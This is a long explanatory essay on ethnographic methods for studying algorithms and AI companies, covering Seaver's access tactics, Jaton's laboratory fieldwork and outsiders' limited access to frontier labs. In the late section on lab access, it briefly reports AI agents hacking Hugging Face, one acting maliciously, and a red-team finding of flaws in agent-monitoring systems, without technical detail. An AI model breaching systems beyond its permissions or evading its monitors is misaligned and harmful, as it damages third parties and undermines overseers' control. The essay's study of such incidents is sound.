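# Ethnographic and Socio-technical Methods for Studying Algorithms in Context

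## What an algorithm is when it is studied in its setting

An algorithm is a defined set of steps that turns an input into an output. The word goes back to twelfth-century Spain, where translators put the arithmetic of Muḥammad ibn Mūsā al-Khwārizmī into Latin, and for centuries "algorism" meant doing sums on paper by a fixed method. Computer scientists adopted the term in the mid-twentieth century. In the early 2010s a few social scientists began to study algorithms too, mostly by looking at the people who build and use them. They have never agreed on how much the word should cover, and the definition a researcher chooses determines what they observe.

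### From a task to code

Rob Kitchin's working paper *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2014) describes programming as two translations. First, a programmer turns a task into a rule set, which states precisely what the program must do and how it should behave in each situation that may arise. Then the programmer writes the rule set in a programming language, as code that a computer can convert into instructions for its processor.

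Pythagoras' theorem gives a rule for finding the longest side of a right-angled triangle: square the two shorter sides, add the squares, and take the square root. In the programming language PHP, this becomes a single line, `$c = sqrt($a*$a + $b*$b);`, which gives 5 for sides of 3 and 4. Even this simple translation into code narrows the theorem's use, because a reader can use the equation a² + b² = c² to find whichever side is missing, while the line of code only computes c.

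Most tasks have no theorem to define them, so programmers must define them themselves. Before Kitchin and his colleagues could count Ireland's "ghost estates", the housing developments that stood unfinished or empty after the 2008 crash, they had to decide how many vacant houses made a development a ghost estate. Defining the task is harder for a search engine, because users enter a few keywords without stating what they want. Often several sets of rules would work, and programmers choose among them for speed, economy or elegance. Budgets, deadlines, the law and the available data narrow the choice further. Kitchin complains that computer science texts mostly present these decisions as a technical matter of design and efficiency.

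### The algorithmic system

The anthropologist Nick Seaver (2018), in *What should an anthropology of algorithms do?*, describes a programmer called Brad, who worked with five other people on the automatic radio stations of a music recommendation company. Brad judged changes to the software by ear. He adjusted the weight of popularity or tempo, entered an artist and listened to the songs that came back. If he liked them, a teammate listened, then the whole team and its product manager, then the rest of the company and small groups of users. Somebody could reject the new version at each of these stages, and it went to every user only after passing them all.

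The textbook definition of an algorithm leaves out Brad's musical judgment, even though what the station plays next month depends on it. Seaver therefore shifted the object of study from the algorithm to the algorithmic system, which consists of an algorithm and the people, data, software and routines that make it work in practice. The systems fieldworkers encounter are particular, unstable and malleable, rather than generic, stable and rigid as people imagine algorithms to be.

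He also uses a 2015 case in which the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had tagged a picture of him and a friend, both African American, as containing gorillas. Alciné complained on Twitter, a Google manager replied within hours, and by the next day the tag was gone. According to a later report in *Wired*, engineers had stopped the software from labelling most nonhuman primates. Nobody can explain that repair from the algorithm alone. The cause of the original error is less clear. Alciné and others blamed a lack of diversity in the training data and in the teams, which is plausible, but Seaver reports no observations from inside Google that would test it.

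Seaver extends his argument to machine learning, where software derives its rules from examples. He says that people still choose the data source, the acceptable error rate and what counts as a good recommendation, and that in practice "there are no unsupervised algorithms". This claim is so broad that it can hardly be false, because people are always involved in some way. It is more useful to ask how much a particular person's choice altered a particular result, and answering that requires evidence.

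In a 2018 interview with Social Science Space, *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism*, Seaver went further and offered a definition he called extremely loose: an algorithm is whatever someone says it is. His example is a dating website whose users guess how the matching works and change their behaviour to suit. The guesses may be wrong, but the engineers then have to allow for the behaviour, so a mistaken belief ends up altering the system. He grants that the recipe-like definition suits a computer scientist who wants to know how efficiently a procedure will run, but he says it also serves to keep people out. An engineer can use the word loosely among colleagues without objection, while an anthropologist who does so in the same room seems not to know the subject.

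### The case for the narrower word

Paul Dourish, in *Algorithms and their others*, a 2016 article, draws a different lesson from the engineers' usage. He studied computer science as an undergraduate, and he wants social scientists to handle "algorithm" with some precision. In the technical sense the word names an abstract, formal description of a computational procedure. It leaves out a great deal that critics put under it:

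- Automation as a whole. When people attack "the algorithm" in credit scoring, they often mean a regime of databases, monitoring, commercial practice and law.
- Most of the code. Real programs also open files, check for errors and keep logs, and the steps of one algorithm may lie scattered among all this. Reading the algorithm back out of the code is hard enough that experts miss mistakes, as they did with Heartbleed, a security flaw in widely trusted software.
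- The architecture, meaning the arrangement of a large system's parts. The procedure that prevents congestion on the internet governs two computers at once, often running software from two organisations, so there is no one place to find it.
- The running machine. Faster computers have made new simulations of nuclear weapons practical, and with them new weapon designs, without any change to the algorithms.

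Dourish gives two reasons for keeping these apart. First, ethnographers should respect the terms of the people they study, and "algorithm" is a programmers' term. Second, critics who give the word their own meaning are unlikely to persuade the engineers whose work they hope to change. He denies that the technical meaning has authority over others, and he warns that scholars who never go beyond it will miss the things around the algorithm that give it its role.

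He is therefore closer to Seaver than the two definitions suggest. Both want to know how practitioners use the word, but they differ over how a critic should then use it. Most of this difficulty goes away if "algorithm" means the procedure and "algorithmic system" means the procedure at work among people. Stuart Geiger (2017) roughly follows this usage in *Beyond opening up the black box*. He reserves "algorithmic" for encoded procedures, which usually but not always run on a computer, and studies how an organisation deploys them. Some writers define what they study more broadly. Kitchin's "socio-technical assemblage" includes hardware, laws and institutions, and Mike Ananny's "networked information algorithm" includes the norms that give data meaning.

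Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, a review of the anthropological literature, objects that a label such as "algorithmic system" groups different things under one name without making any of them easier to observe. He prefers "algorithmic ecologies", which he examines through imaginaries, infrastructures, interfaces, identities, and investments and interests. The list is a useful reminder of where to look, but "ecology" is open to the same objection. Studying an algorithm together with its setting also risks losing sight of the procedure itself. *Democratic Algorithms* (2024), which deals with recommender systems at a broadcaster, takes this wider approach but insists on keeping the technical part in view.

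### Kinds of opacity

Opacity is any condition that keeps people from knowing how a system works. Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds in a 2016 article on machine learning, and later writers have added two.

Secrecy is the most familiar of Burrell's three kinds of opacity. Companies and public bodies guard their code and data as valuable property. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people could not read the code if they had it. The third arises when a program learns from examples and builds its own way of classifying things, which even experts may be unable to follow. Dourish illustrates this with handwriting recognition software, which learns what arrangements of strokes go with which letters without having any concept of an alphabet. Similarly, a credit card company may block a purchase as suspicious without being able to tell the customer exactly why.

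Angèle Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, adds that size makes algorithms hard to understand. Google's internet services ran on more than two billion lines of code by a 2015 count, and in a system that large even the programmers often cannot tell which part produced a given decision. Geiger points to local organisational culture as another obstacle. Even on Wikipedia, which has a strong open-source ethos, newcomers have to learn from experience what the bots are for and how veterans work with them.

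Each kind needs its own remedy. Publishing the code ends secrecy but doesn't address the other kinds. Dourish expected audits to work best against secrecy, to remain a job for specialists, and to reveal little about learned models. Fieldwork is best suited to Geiger's kind, because fieldworkers already learn a group's customs.

One of the cases Dourish retells fits none of the five well. Activists in the Occupy Wall Street movement noticed that their protest never became a "trending topic" on Twitter, and some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied it. They knew which factors the ranking used and how it weighted them, but they still could not say why the protest had failed to trend, because they would have needed to reconstruct what millions of users were posting, minute by minute, at the time. Reading the full algorithm would not have given them that data.

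### What ethnographers do

Ethnography is research based on prolonged observation of a group's everyday activity, often with some participation. Christin describes its aim as understanding people's representations, practices and cultures, typically through interviews and in-person observation. Many ethnographers start with a preliminary question and revise it as they gather material. In participant observation, the researcher takes part in the group's work while observing it, for instance by writing code with a team. Autoethnography uses the researcher's own experience as the main material.

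A thick description reports what people did and what it meant in their setting. A thin account of Brad's afternoon would record that he lowered one weight, raised another and played some songs. A thick one would also explain what made a song sound out of place to him and why his colleagues treated a programmer's taste as a proper test of software.

Reflexivity means examining how the researcher's position and actions shape what the research finds. Seaver gives an example from his own discipline, anthropology, whose researchers tend to take on the role of defending the human against the computer. He calls this role the "analog slot". Researchers in this role look for context, feeling and culture everywhere except among the engineers, which makes it easy to treat engineers as purely rational technicians. They then find that algorithms are cold and inhuman because of where they chose to look.

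Christin compares ethnography with two other approaches to opaque systems, algorithmic audits and cultural and historical critique. Audits apply statistical tests to a system's outputs. For example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 10,000 defendants' files from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS discriminated against African Americans. An audit can detect a pattern of harm across thousands of cases, which no fieldworker could do by watching, but its inputs and outputs don't show how the developers came to build the system that way. Critique connects algorithms to longer histories of racism, surveillance and markets, but is often too general to capture local practice.

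### Four difficulties and six approaches

Kitchin's 2014 paper lists four difficulties that any of these researchers will face, the first of which is access. Companies write their most important code in private and have reason to keep it secret, since rivals could copy it and users could game it. Open-source projects are easier to access, but they rarely include the proprietary systems that researchers most want to see.

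The next difficulty is that algorithms are heterogeneous and embedded. Programmers combine each one with hundreds of others, many of them taken from code libraries, and probably no single programmer understands all of a large system. Nick Montfort and his co-authors wrote in 2012 that the working of code is always knowable, but they did so in a book about a one-line program.

Algorithms also change constantly. Google or Facebook may run dozens of versions at once to compare them, so a user could get a different version five seconds later, and a study of any one version is only a snapshot. Finally, the effects of algorithms are hard to predict. When two researchers typed the same terms into Google's search box from two locations, they got different autocomplete suggestions. Kitchin concludes that researchers should not generalise from a single encounter, and recommends comparing several cases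 or repeating an experiment under different conditions. The journal version, Kitchin (2016), *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, came out online in February 2016 and in print in 2017. It reduces the difficulties to three, keeping access and embedding and using a single heading for how an algorithm's work depends on context.

Both versions discuss six approaches and recommend combining them. In the working paper they are:

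1. Examining source code shows how rules and parameters turn input into output, but it takes someone who knows both programming and the subject matter, and it detaches the algorithm from its use.
2. Reflexively producing code, in which researchers write a program and analyse their own choices, brings out the false starts that textbooks omit, although watching oneself may alter the work and the program may never affect anyone's life.
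3. Reverse engineering, which means feeding chosen inputs to a closed system and comparing the outputs, indicates which factors count but rarely how the system combines them.
4. Interviewing designers or observing a coding team uncovers intentions and arguments that the code does not record, while the details of the algorithm can easily go unexamined.
5. Unpacking the full socio-technical assemblage, through company documents, tenders, legal standards and trade fairs, can show why an organisation turned a task over to software at all, but the access and labour involved usually call for a team of researchers.
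6. Examining how algorithms work in the world shows effects, workarounds and resistance that the designers never planned, and throws only some light on how a closed system is put together.

The weakness of team studies was already visible in the two available to Kitchin, which explain a good deal about how software gets made but don't examine the algorithms themselves in detail. Scott Rosenberg followed one company's attempt to build a new product for three years, with access to its managers, meetings and chat rooms. Yuri Takhteyev joined an open-source project in Rio de Janeiro and wrote code for it. Six years after Kitchin, Christin still found few ethnographies that explicitly examined the inner workings of an algorithmic system.

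## Getting access and gathering material

Ethnographers who want to watch engineers build an algorithmic system usually need a company's permission, and companies have little reason to give it. Seaver told Jerzak (2023) in an interview that getting into music recommendation companies had been very hard and had probably become harder since. His 2017 article *Algorithms as culture* gathers the tactics he wished he had known as a graduate student. *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* (Carrigan, 2019) and the blog inkdroid (2018) summarise these tactics, with long extracts. Little in them is new, as Seaver told Social Science Space. Anthropologists had already studied Freemasons and stage magicians, who also keep their methods secret, and in the 1990s Hugh Gusterson developed a similar approach to studying nuclear weapons scientists.

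The researcher first has to decide what the study needs to find out. Learning the exact ranking formula a streaming service used on a given day requires its code, which the researcher will almost certainly not get. Seaver wanted to understand the culture around the software, such as what engineers think taste is, and evidence about that is available in many places outside the company. This focus also helps when systems keep changing, because engineers may replace a formula within weeks but keep their ideas about music for longer and take them to conferences and new jobs. A fieldworker therefore lists many people and places, starts with those accessible without permission, and dates every note, since the software an engineer described in March may be gone by June. Such a study can seldom establish what the system did to a particular user on a particular day.

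### Seaver's tactics

Researchers must keep negotiating access after they are allowed in, because an engineer who agrees to talk may repeat the company's official position and a friendly manager may leave. Seaver therefore treats access as a negotiation that lasts the whole study. He wants fieldworkers to keep notes on its "texture", meaning how they obtained each piece of information and what made it difficult. Even a non-disclosure agreement is useful material, since its terms show what the company considers worth protecting. Such notes are weaker evidence of why a company withholds something, because an outsider can't tell whether a file was held back because it was embarrassing or because nobody had time to check it.

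Scavenging means piecing together information from many sources. Seaver compared engineers' off-the-record talk with press releases and with the engineers' social media posts. He read mailing lists and patent applications, and he went to hackathons, where programmers build something together in a day or two. Conference hallways were especially useful because people from different companies discussed their work there while avoiding what they had promised to keep secret. During the talks, he noticed which musicians the speakers chose as examples, because these choices partly revealed how the engineers thought music varied. A graph might run from Britney Spears to Finnish black metal.

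The same tactic works on today's AI companies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) read the public job advertisements of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. An advertisement for a camera software engineer, for example, suggests a device with a camera, though the company may drop the plan before announcing it. The journalist Jasmine Sun gathers material at the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI researchers, and in off-the-record interviews. In a podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Sun recalled a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans do, but she did not think this view was common inside the laboratories. People at parties voice beliefs that a press office would not publish, but these conversations give little idea of how many people hold them.

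Ethnographers generally prefer watching people to asking them questions, but with a secretive company they may only get interviews. Seaver treats the interview as fieldwork in its own right. The researcher notes how the meeting came about as well as what the person said, and then goes back, because some of Seaver's interviewees stopped repeating the company line only after several conversations. He also liked to ask engineers to explain basic techniques he already understood. People tend to use comparisons when they teach, and his interviewees likened their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing. Seaver thinks these frames of reference matter because a recommender is the result of many ordinary decisions. That is plausible, but an interview alone cannot confirm it, since an engineer who compares the work to gardening may still write the same code as everyone else on the team.

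Researchers need to listen to company documents in a similar way. Seaver reads them for conflicting voices, or "heteroglossia", a term he takes from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. People say that "Facebook" believes something, although the words may have come from a founder, an engineering team or a social media intern. Managers only partly succeed in making these sources agree. The reader tries to work out who was speaking, to whom, and where the speakers contradict one another. Readers can also miss irony. In a passage that Carrigan quotes, Seaver suspects that some of the crude beliefs critics attribute to programmers are jokes the critics didn't get.

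*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) takes a very different approach, combining computational counts with close reading of corporate texts. It measures how often terms such as "ethics" and "safety" occurred in OpenAI's web articles and publications from December 2015 to July 2025, then examines how the company framed them. Counting can show a shift over ten years that no employee would remember accurately. But a count for the whole company treats it as one speaker, which is the habit Seaver warns against, and neither counting nor close reading can recover a position that somebody argued for unsuccessfully before publication.

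Language models add a difficulty that Seaver did not face in 2017. *Configuration Work* (2025) explains that each user gets different output from a closed commercial service, and that workers often start using these services on their own initiative. Some uses are frowned upon in their workplaces, so they may not want to talk about them. The researchers therefore set up a studio where participants follow a protocol that deliberately strains their usual ways of working, so that the model's part in them is easier to see. This brings hidden use into the open, but it also means that the researchers have produced some of what they observe.

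### Where the researcher stands

An outside interviewer has no employment contract, and usually nobody at the company is entitled to read the draft. The main restrictions are the promises made to people who spoke off the record. But an outsider mostly hears about work and rarely sees it. Outsiders also run some risk of capture, which means coming to share the hosts' view of what matters, or keeping quiet to stay welcome. After a harsh article, people may refuse further interviews.

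An observer who has a company's permission can see the rooms, the people and sometimes the machines. The company chooses which ones, and can limit what the observer may repeat as a condition of the visit. This selection is one source of capture, where the observer comes to share the company's view. Even an observer who is fair to everyone the company introduces may never meet the person who disagreed.

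A researcher learns much more by joining the team. *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) draws on Wilson's fieldwork from 2023 to 2025 as an intern at a Toronto company that designs chips for running AI models. He describes the midnight delivery of the first prototypes and engineers who sniff circuit boards to find a burning component, a habit an outside interviewer would hardly know to ask about. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author spent 12 weeks as a recognised member of a development team, joining its meetings and informal discussions to learn the reasons for decisions as the team made them.

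A researcher who gains access as an intern or team member owes the company confidentiality and owes colleagues much more. Wilson concludes that AI depends on the work of huge numbers of people whom the public never sees, and his colleagues at the chip company said much the same about themselves. They may well be right, but Wilson had worked beside them for a long time, which may have influenced his conclusion, and readers have no second account to compare with his.

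Keeping a critical distance does not always protect a researcher either. Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) describes a researcher named Brooks who studied the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The institute was also observing him, and it valued him because he was an outsider, a graduate student from a fairly radical department.

Researchers employed by a company usually have the most access and the least freedom. Technology companies have hired anthropologists for decades. Intel hired its first, John Sherry, in 1997 and Genevieve Bell the following year. An employee can see internal records that no visitor would get, but the employer sets the research question, owns the data and pays the researcher's salary.

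### The Atlassian study

All of this applied to David Rheams, who worked for Atlassian, which makes the workplace software Jira and Confluence. His 2024 case study, *Ethnographic Perspectives on AI Chatbots in Customer Support*, describes how his team built and tested an AI assistant for support engineers, who answer customers' technical questions. At the time, people saw AI as a threat to customer service jobs, and the technology industry was laying off workers. Rheams was advising senior leaders and helping to build a tool that the engineers had reason to fear.

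The study ran from March to August 2023. Thirty engineers could type questions into a private Slack channel. The assistant restated each question, summarised its sources and drafted a reply, which the engineer marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers sent out three questionnaires and analysed 100 completed support tickets, comparing the assistant's drafts with what the engineers had sent. They also recorded about 17 hours of interviews and shadowing sessions. During the shadowing, Rheams watched over Zoom while an engineer worked and explained each decision aloud. He scheduled the shadowing before the interview so he could ask about what he had seen.

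The tickets showed that the ratings alone were misleading, because engineers would mark a draft as correct and helpful and then use hardly any of it. The assistant's words made up less than 20% of the text in these tickets, rarely more than a few phrases or bullet points. Most engineers wanted the reply to be in their own voice and took pride in writing it. Engineers with about two years at Atlassian saved the most time. New hires saved far less because they did not yet know enough to ask the right question and had to work harder to check the answer.

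Rheams could see all this because he was an employee. To address the drawbacks, he began interviews by stating his position and admitting that he worried about influencing the answers. He says this led to some of the study's most surprising insights. But the engineers were still talking to someone who worked for their employer. The team told them that the assistant would augment them, not replace them, while the same study produced a business case for further AI in customer support. Rheams came to think that the team had to look well beyond the chatbot it was testing, and that engineers needed occasions to talk about AI apart from their daily tasks. His published account has much more on confidence and creativity than on what the engineers feared. An outsider with no link to management might have heard more about those fears but would never have seen the tickets.

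### Consent, anonymity and the right to veto

Consent is awkward when the employer runs the study, since refusing may look like disloyalty. Rheams's team let engineers withdraw from the study without giving a reason, and got managers to agree that refusing would not count against anyone. Managers could not open the recordings. The researchers told each engineer that they were studying the software, not the engineer's skill, that nothing said would appear in a performance review, and that they would ask before quoting. Some engineers opted out, which may have left a group that liked AI more than their colleagues did. Rheams acknowledges this risk and thinks it was worth taking.

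Rheams does not promise full anonymity, because nobody can inside a company. The team logged almost every click on the assistant and linked it to an individual user. It then removed the names of people and teams from its reports, but that may not be enough to hide who they are. The case study mentions an engineer from Brazil who checked whether a Portuguese pun would survive in English, and with only thirty participants, his colleagues could probably identify him. The safeguards Rheams lists also cover only the engineers, although the tickets contained customers' requests.

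Hiding a company's identity is hardly easier. Wilson calls the company he studied "NextChipAI", but he also gives its city, its product, its manufacturer in Taiwan and the spring when its prototypes arrived. Anyone in the chip business could draw up a short list of candidates. He could have changed these details, but that would have made the account harder to check.

Interviewees are seldom the only people with a say over publication. One documented example is METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems and publishes the terms it has agreed with AI companies. Some earlier arrangements required it to submit evaluation reports for a company's review and approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave up the right to approve the publication as a whole. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR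 noted these changes explicitly only in some cases. A company could also withdraw without this being disclosed, provided it did so before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a company missing from the report never joined or dropped out. Researchers' dependence on companies matters as well as the companies' formal rights. METR states that companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use, and it presumably wants to be invited to do further evaluations.

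### How far anyone has got inside a frontier laboratory

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ethnography based on prolonged observation of a team that trains models at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The existing accounts come from journalism, technical inspection and fieldwork in the surrounding community.

Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, seems to have had the longest access to the people. He spent months reporting on Anthropic, beginning with a visit in May 2025. *What Is Claude?* reports that eight of the company's ten floors were closed to outsiders, guards stopped him whenever he strayed, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. He adds in a Fresh Air interview, *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), that public relations staff minded him throughout.

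He still learned a good deal. He reported how employees teased and tricked the version of Anthropic's Claude model that ran a small shop in the lunchroom, and he sat with the mathematician Joshua Batson while Batson examined the model's workings with an internal tool. Some employees told him openly that the company should slow down or even stop. He found little conflict among them, and on Fresh Air he praised the integrity only of the people he had talked to, which was the right caution after a supervised visit. One reader of the article, an academic author, complained that it ignored the writers whose books Anthropic had pirated, whom he would not have met on the tenth floor.

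Outside investigators have had closer access to the systems, but for shorter periods. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and concentrated on a single week of the agents' activity (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

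The investigators worked under tight terms, according to passages from the full report quoted on the forum LessWrong. The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They could not query the model most involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. There were so many transcripts that the investigators relied on another OpenAI model to read them, at OpenAI's expense, and in one case its output did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Some commenters refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI could redact the report and withhold future access. Others pointed out that the alternative was to rely solely on OpenAI's own account. Both points are reasonable, but the narrow scope seems a bigger problem than the redactions, since METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions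 except where the report says so.

The investigators' task was to explain what the agents did, and six days would have been far too short to study the staff. The closest work to an ethnography of the staff is by Spencer Kaplan, an anthropology doctoral student at Yale. According to its page on Kaplan, the Wenner-Gren Foundation approved a grant in April 2024 for his study of generative AI researchers in San Francisco. According to NYU's page, he is interested in developers who say they can neither understand nor control the systems they build. He is writing the ethnography, and the Foresight Institute's page on him listed an internship at Microsoft Research for the summer of 2026. These pages place his fieldwork in the Bay Area's research community but do not mention a frontier laboratory letting him watch its teams at work.

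Outsiders have seen demonstrations, lunchrooms, monitoring systems and transcripts of agents' reasoning. The main gap in their access is the routine meetings where staff choose training data, argue about a bad test result or decide that a model is ready.

### Short visits

Visitors who stay only a few hours at each organisation can see far more of them. In May 2026 the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert published *Notes from inside China's AI labs* in Interconnects. He describes stopping at Alibaba's Beijing campus on the way from the airport and then visiting six organisations in 36 hours: Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.ai. *Eight Days in China*, by White, who travelled with Lambert, likewise describes a relentless schedule with many private conversations. White had several years of contacts to draw on.

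Working quickly let Lambert compare laboratories. He found that students did a large share of the core work at all of them, that most developers loved Anthropic's Claude despite a nominal ban, and that researchers often built their own training environments because they had a low opinion of those sold by outside suppliers. Someone who spent the same year inside Moonshot could not have said whether any of this was true elsewhere.

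Lambert's explanations are shakier because they rest on brief conversations he had as a foreign guest. He first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss the social effects of AI to extreme humility. On 7 May he withdrew this and pointed to their upbringing and education, in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. Months of fieldwork could have shown whether the same people talked about these questions among themselves.

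Lambert also wrote that Chinese laboratories felt like an ecosystem, without the tribal hostility he knew from the United States. A commenter who claimed to work at one of them replied that the tribalism was real but that people probably hadn't wanted to show it to a visitor. One anonymous comment can't establish what Chinese laboratories are like, but Lambert had almost no way of catching such an error himself, because a team can easily be polite about its rivals for an afternoon. Seaver's fieldwork consisted largely of sitting in meetings and killing time at a desk, and people find it much harder to keep up appearances in front of someone who is there every day.

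## Observing a team that builds an algorithmic system

In *The Constitution of Algorithms*, Florian Jaton (2021) reports on more than two years that he spent at a desk in a Swiss computer science laboratory. He arrived in November 2013 as a sociologist with no training in computer science. The professors he first approached found his questions too abstract, and he got in largely because the institute's management had begun to seek closer ties with the humanities. The laboratory's ten to sixteen members, most of them doctoral students, worked on software for processing photographs. Jaton had the same access and duties as they did, including giving at least one talk about his own work each semester. He calls the laboratory "the Lab", although he thanks its director, Sabine Süsstrunk of EPFL in Lausanne, by name in his acknowledgements.

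### Following a course of action

His method, the laboratory study, dates from the 1970s, when a few sociologists began to sit in on the daily work of natural scientists because they distrusted tidy accounts of how science proceeds. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979) became the best-known example. The two compared themselves to an explorer who lives with a remote people and returns with a preliminary report. They described how a molecule in the brain became an accepted fact largely through "inscriptions", the readings, tables and graphs that researchers collected, compared and exchanged.

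Jaton had a practical reason to copy them, since computer science papers and textbooks don't record what people did at their desks. A paper presents a result and the case for it over its rivals, leaving out the doubts and false starts, while a textbook describes for students how the work should be done.

The unit of observation is the course of action, a chronological sequence of gestures, looks, remarks, movements and interactions with equipment that may end in a product such as a script or a database. The observer first learns enough of the trade to follow a conversation, as Jaton did by taking classes in signal processing and Python. The observer then joins a project that has a problem but no solution, and stays until the team has a working program or gives up. The notes should cover what people said and did, what was on their screens, which files they changed and which proposals they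 dropped. Dropped proposals matter most, because the final code rarely contains any trace of them.

To explain why the team chose one design over others, the researcher goes back through the notes to each point where the team could have chosen differently. The notes should show what the options were, who argued for which, what stood in the way (a deadline, a price, a missing skill) and what the team did next. Interviews help fill gaps in the notes. Jaton conducted twenty-five interviews, at first to learn how his colleagues saw their work and later to revisit events he had only partly understood. He found them less valuable than the talk over coffee and at the pub.

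He left with about a thousand pages of handwritten notes, two thousand text files and hundreds of recordings, which he searched with small programs he wrote. He got little of the material for his case studies from the weekly laboratory meetings, because people went there to present results. Much more came from project meetings and from watching people at their desks.

Desk work was hard to observe, however. Jaton told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon in an interview that the programmers were often too absorbed to interrupt and that he understood little of their code. After discussing the problem at a weekly meeting, the laboratory agreed that Jaton would take on a small image-processing project himself and could call for help whenever he got stuck. In eight such sessions, a colleague sat next to him and programmed while he recorded the screens and the conversation. People explain more to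 a struggling beginner than they say aloud when working alone, so the sessions let Jaton hear the programmers' reasoning but also differed from their ordinary coding.

The method is slow. Jaton says that a small and apparently trivial course of action can take a dozen pages to describe, and his book has room for three case studies. The method also favours what an observer can see. Jaton came to think he could explain almost everything without referring to what went on inside his colleagues' heads. He was likely to reach that view from a logbook of gestures and screens, which would not record a programmer working out the answer on the train home.

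### Ground-truthing, programming and formulating

Jaton sorts what he saw into three activities. One of them, ground-truthing, is the making of a ground truth, the set of answers that a team treats as correct when it trains or tests a model. These answers can be very simple. In *Groundwork for AI*, Jaton (2023) gives the example of a public collection of 32,203 photographs for face detection. Each face is labelled with a rectangle, recorded as four numbers for the horizontal and vertical position of its starting corner, its width and its height.

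Programming means writing numbered lines of symbols that make a computer do something. Formulating means reworking the material into a form mathematicians have already defined, so that their results apply to it. For instance, a photograph becomes a grid of numbers that linear algebra can handle. Jaton regards machine learning as a bold and costly attempt to automate formulating. The three activities overlapped in the laboratory, and he expects other fieldworkers to identify more.

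### An algorithm that began in a cafeteria

In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) follows a project by three young computer scientists, from a meeting he had with them in the laboratory's cafeteria on 7 November 2013 to the rejection of their paper seven months later. They wanted to write a new algorithm for saliency detection, which means picking out the parts of a photograph that catch a viewer's eye. Jaton had read some of the literature the day before the meeting and couldn't see how anyone could compute this, since different people notice different things.

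Until 2007, researchers in the field also had no agreed answers for ordinary photographs, so they could not compare algorithms on them. Liu and colleagues then narrowed the question to the one object in a picture that first attracts attention. They collected 130,099 images and kept the 20,840 that, in their judgment, had a single such object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each picture, and Liu's team kept the roughly 13,000 pictures on which the rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common. Nine more people then labelled 5,000 of these. The procedure produced clear answers by removing the pictures people disagreed about, and for years afterwards researchers compared algorithms mainly on photographs with one obvious subject.

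The Group thought that real photographs were more cluttered than this. They wanted an algorithm that could find several objects at once, including faces, and rank them by importance. The plan also suited their skills, because one of them had worked on separating objects from their background and another on detecting faces. And they could now pay people online to label pictures, which had been much harder to arrange in 2007.

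They spent November and December choosing 800 photographs, mostly from Flickr. Of these, 632 contained faces. At one meeting, a member recognised a few of the basketball players in some pictures and worried that other people would too, and would then mark a face because it was famous. The Group decided to avoid such pictures because they did not want their algorithm to model fame.

On 12 December the team had to decide what to ask the online workers to draw. One member suggested that the workers might trace the outline of each object. Another, GY, replied that this would be either sloppy or too slow and expensive. He also argued that the laboratory could draw the outlines itself, because people disagree about which object in a picture matters but hardly ever about where an object such as a tree ends. The team decided to ask the workers for rectangles. This exchange contains everything the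 method is meant to capture: a discarded option, the reasons against it, the person who gave them and a consequence that Jaton could follow.

By January 2014 the Group had written seven scripts, about a thousand lines of code, to collect the rectangles. Thirty paid workers drew tens of thousands of them, at a cost of roughly $950. The Group's software overlaid the rectangles for each picture to show where the workers agreed, and removed the weaker regions using a standard threshold. The Group then spent a week tracing the objects' outlines by hand and gave each object the average weight of its region. The finished answers therefore combined the workers' opinions about what was important with the Group's opinion about where each object ended.

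The Group could not write the algorithm until this point. They chose 250 of the 800 pictures at random, looked for numerical features that linked the pictures to the answers, and turned these into code, which took almost a month. They used the remaining pictures to compare their algorithm with published ones. Two standard measures are precision, the share of the items an algorithm picks out that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct items that it picks out. In an example Jaton invents, an algorithm picks out 30 of 48 correct items and 12 wrong ones. Its recall is 30/48, or 0.625, and its precision is 30/42, or 0.71. Both figures depend on what people had marked as correct beforehand. The Group's algorithm performed better than all the published ones in the comparison, which used the Group's own pictures.

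In June 2014 a major European conference rejected the paper. The three reviewers found the technical work sound but objected that the Group had tested the algorithm only on a ground truth it had built itself. BJ, another member, told Jaton that the older collections made no sense as a test because most of them had no more than ten pictures with faces: "You always have a bird or something like this." A year later the Group submitted the same algorithm and pictures to a smaller conference, but presented the ground truth as the main contribution, and won the prize for the best short paper.

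Jaton concludes that "to a certain extent we get the algorithms of our ground truths". The episode supports this well, because the paper's reception depended on whose pictures and labels counted as the test. But his further claim, that two algorithms built from different ground truths cannot be ranked against each other at all, is too strong. He reproduces a 2013 comparison in which researchers ran competing algorithms on three different collections. Like Liu's, these collections treated each part of a picture as either salient or not, but the Group could still have used them as well. Readers could then have seen from a poor score on pictures of birds, for example, where the algorithm performed worse in exchange for handling faces and clutter. One reviewer had even suggested reporting results separately for pictures with and without faces, which seems fair. Jaton believes the Group's algorithm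 would have lost to its competitors on the older collections, and he is probably right, although nobody tested this.

### What earlier studies of teams left out

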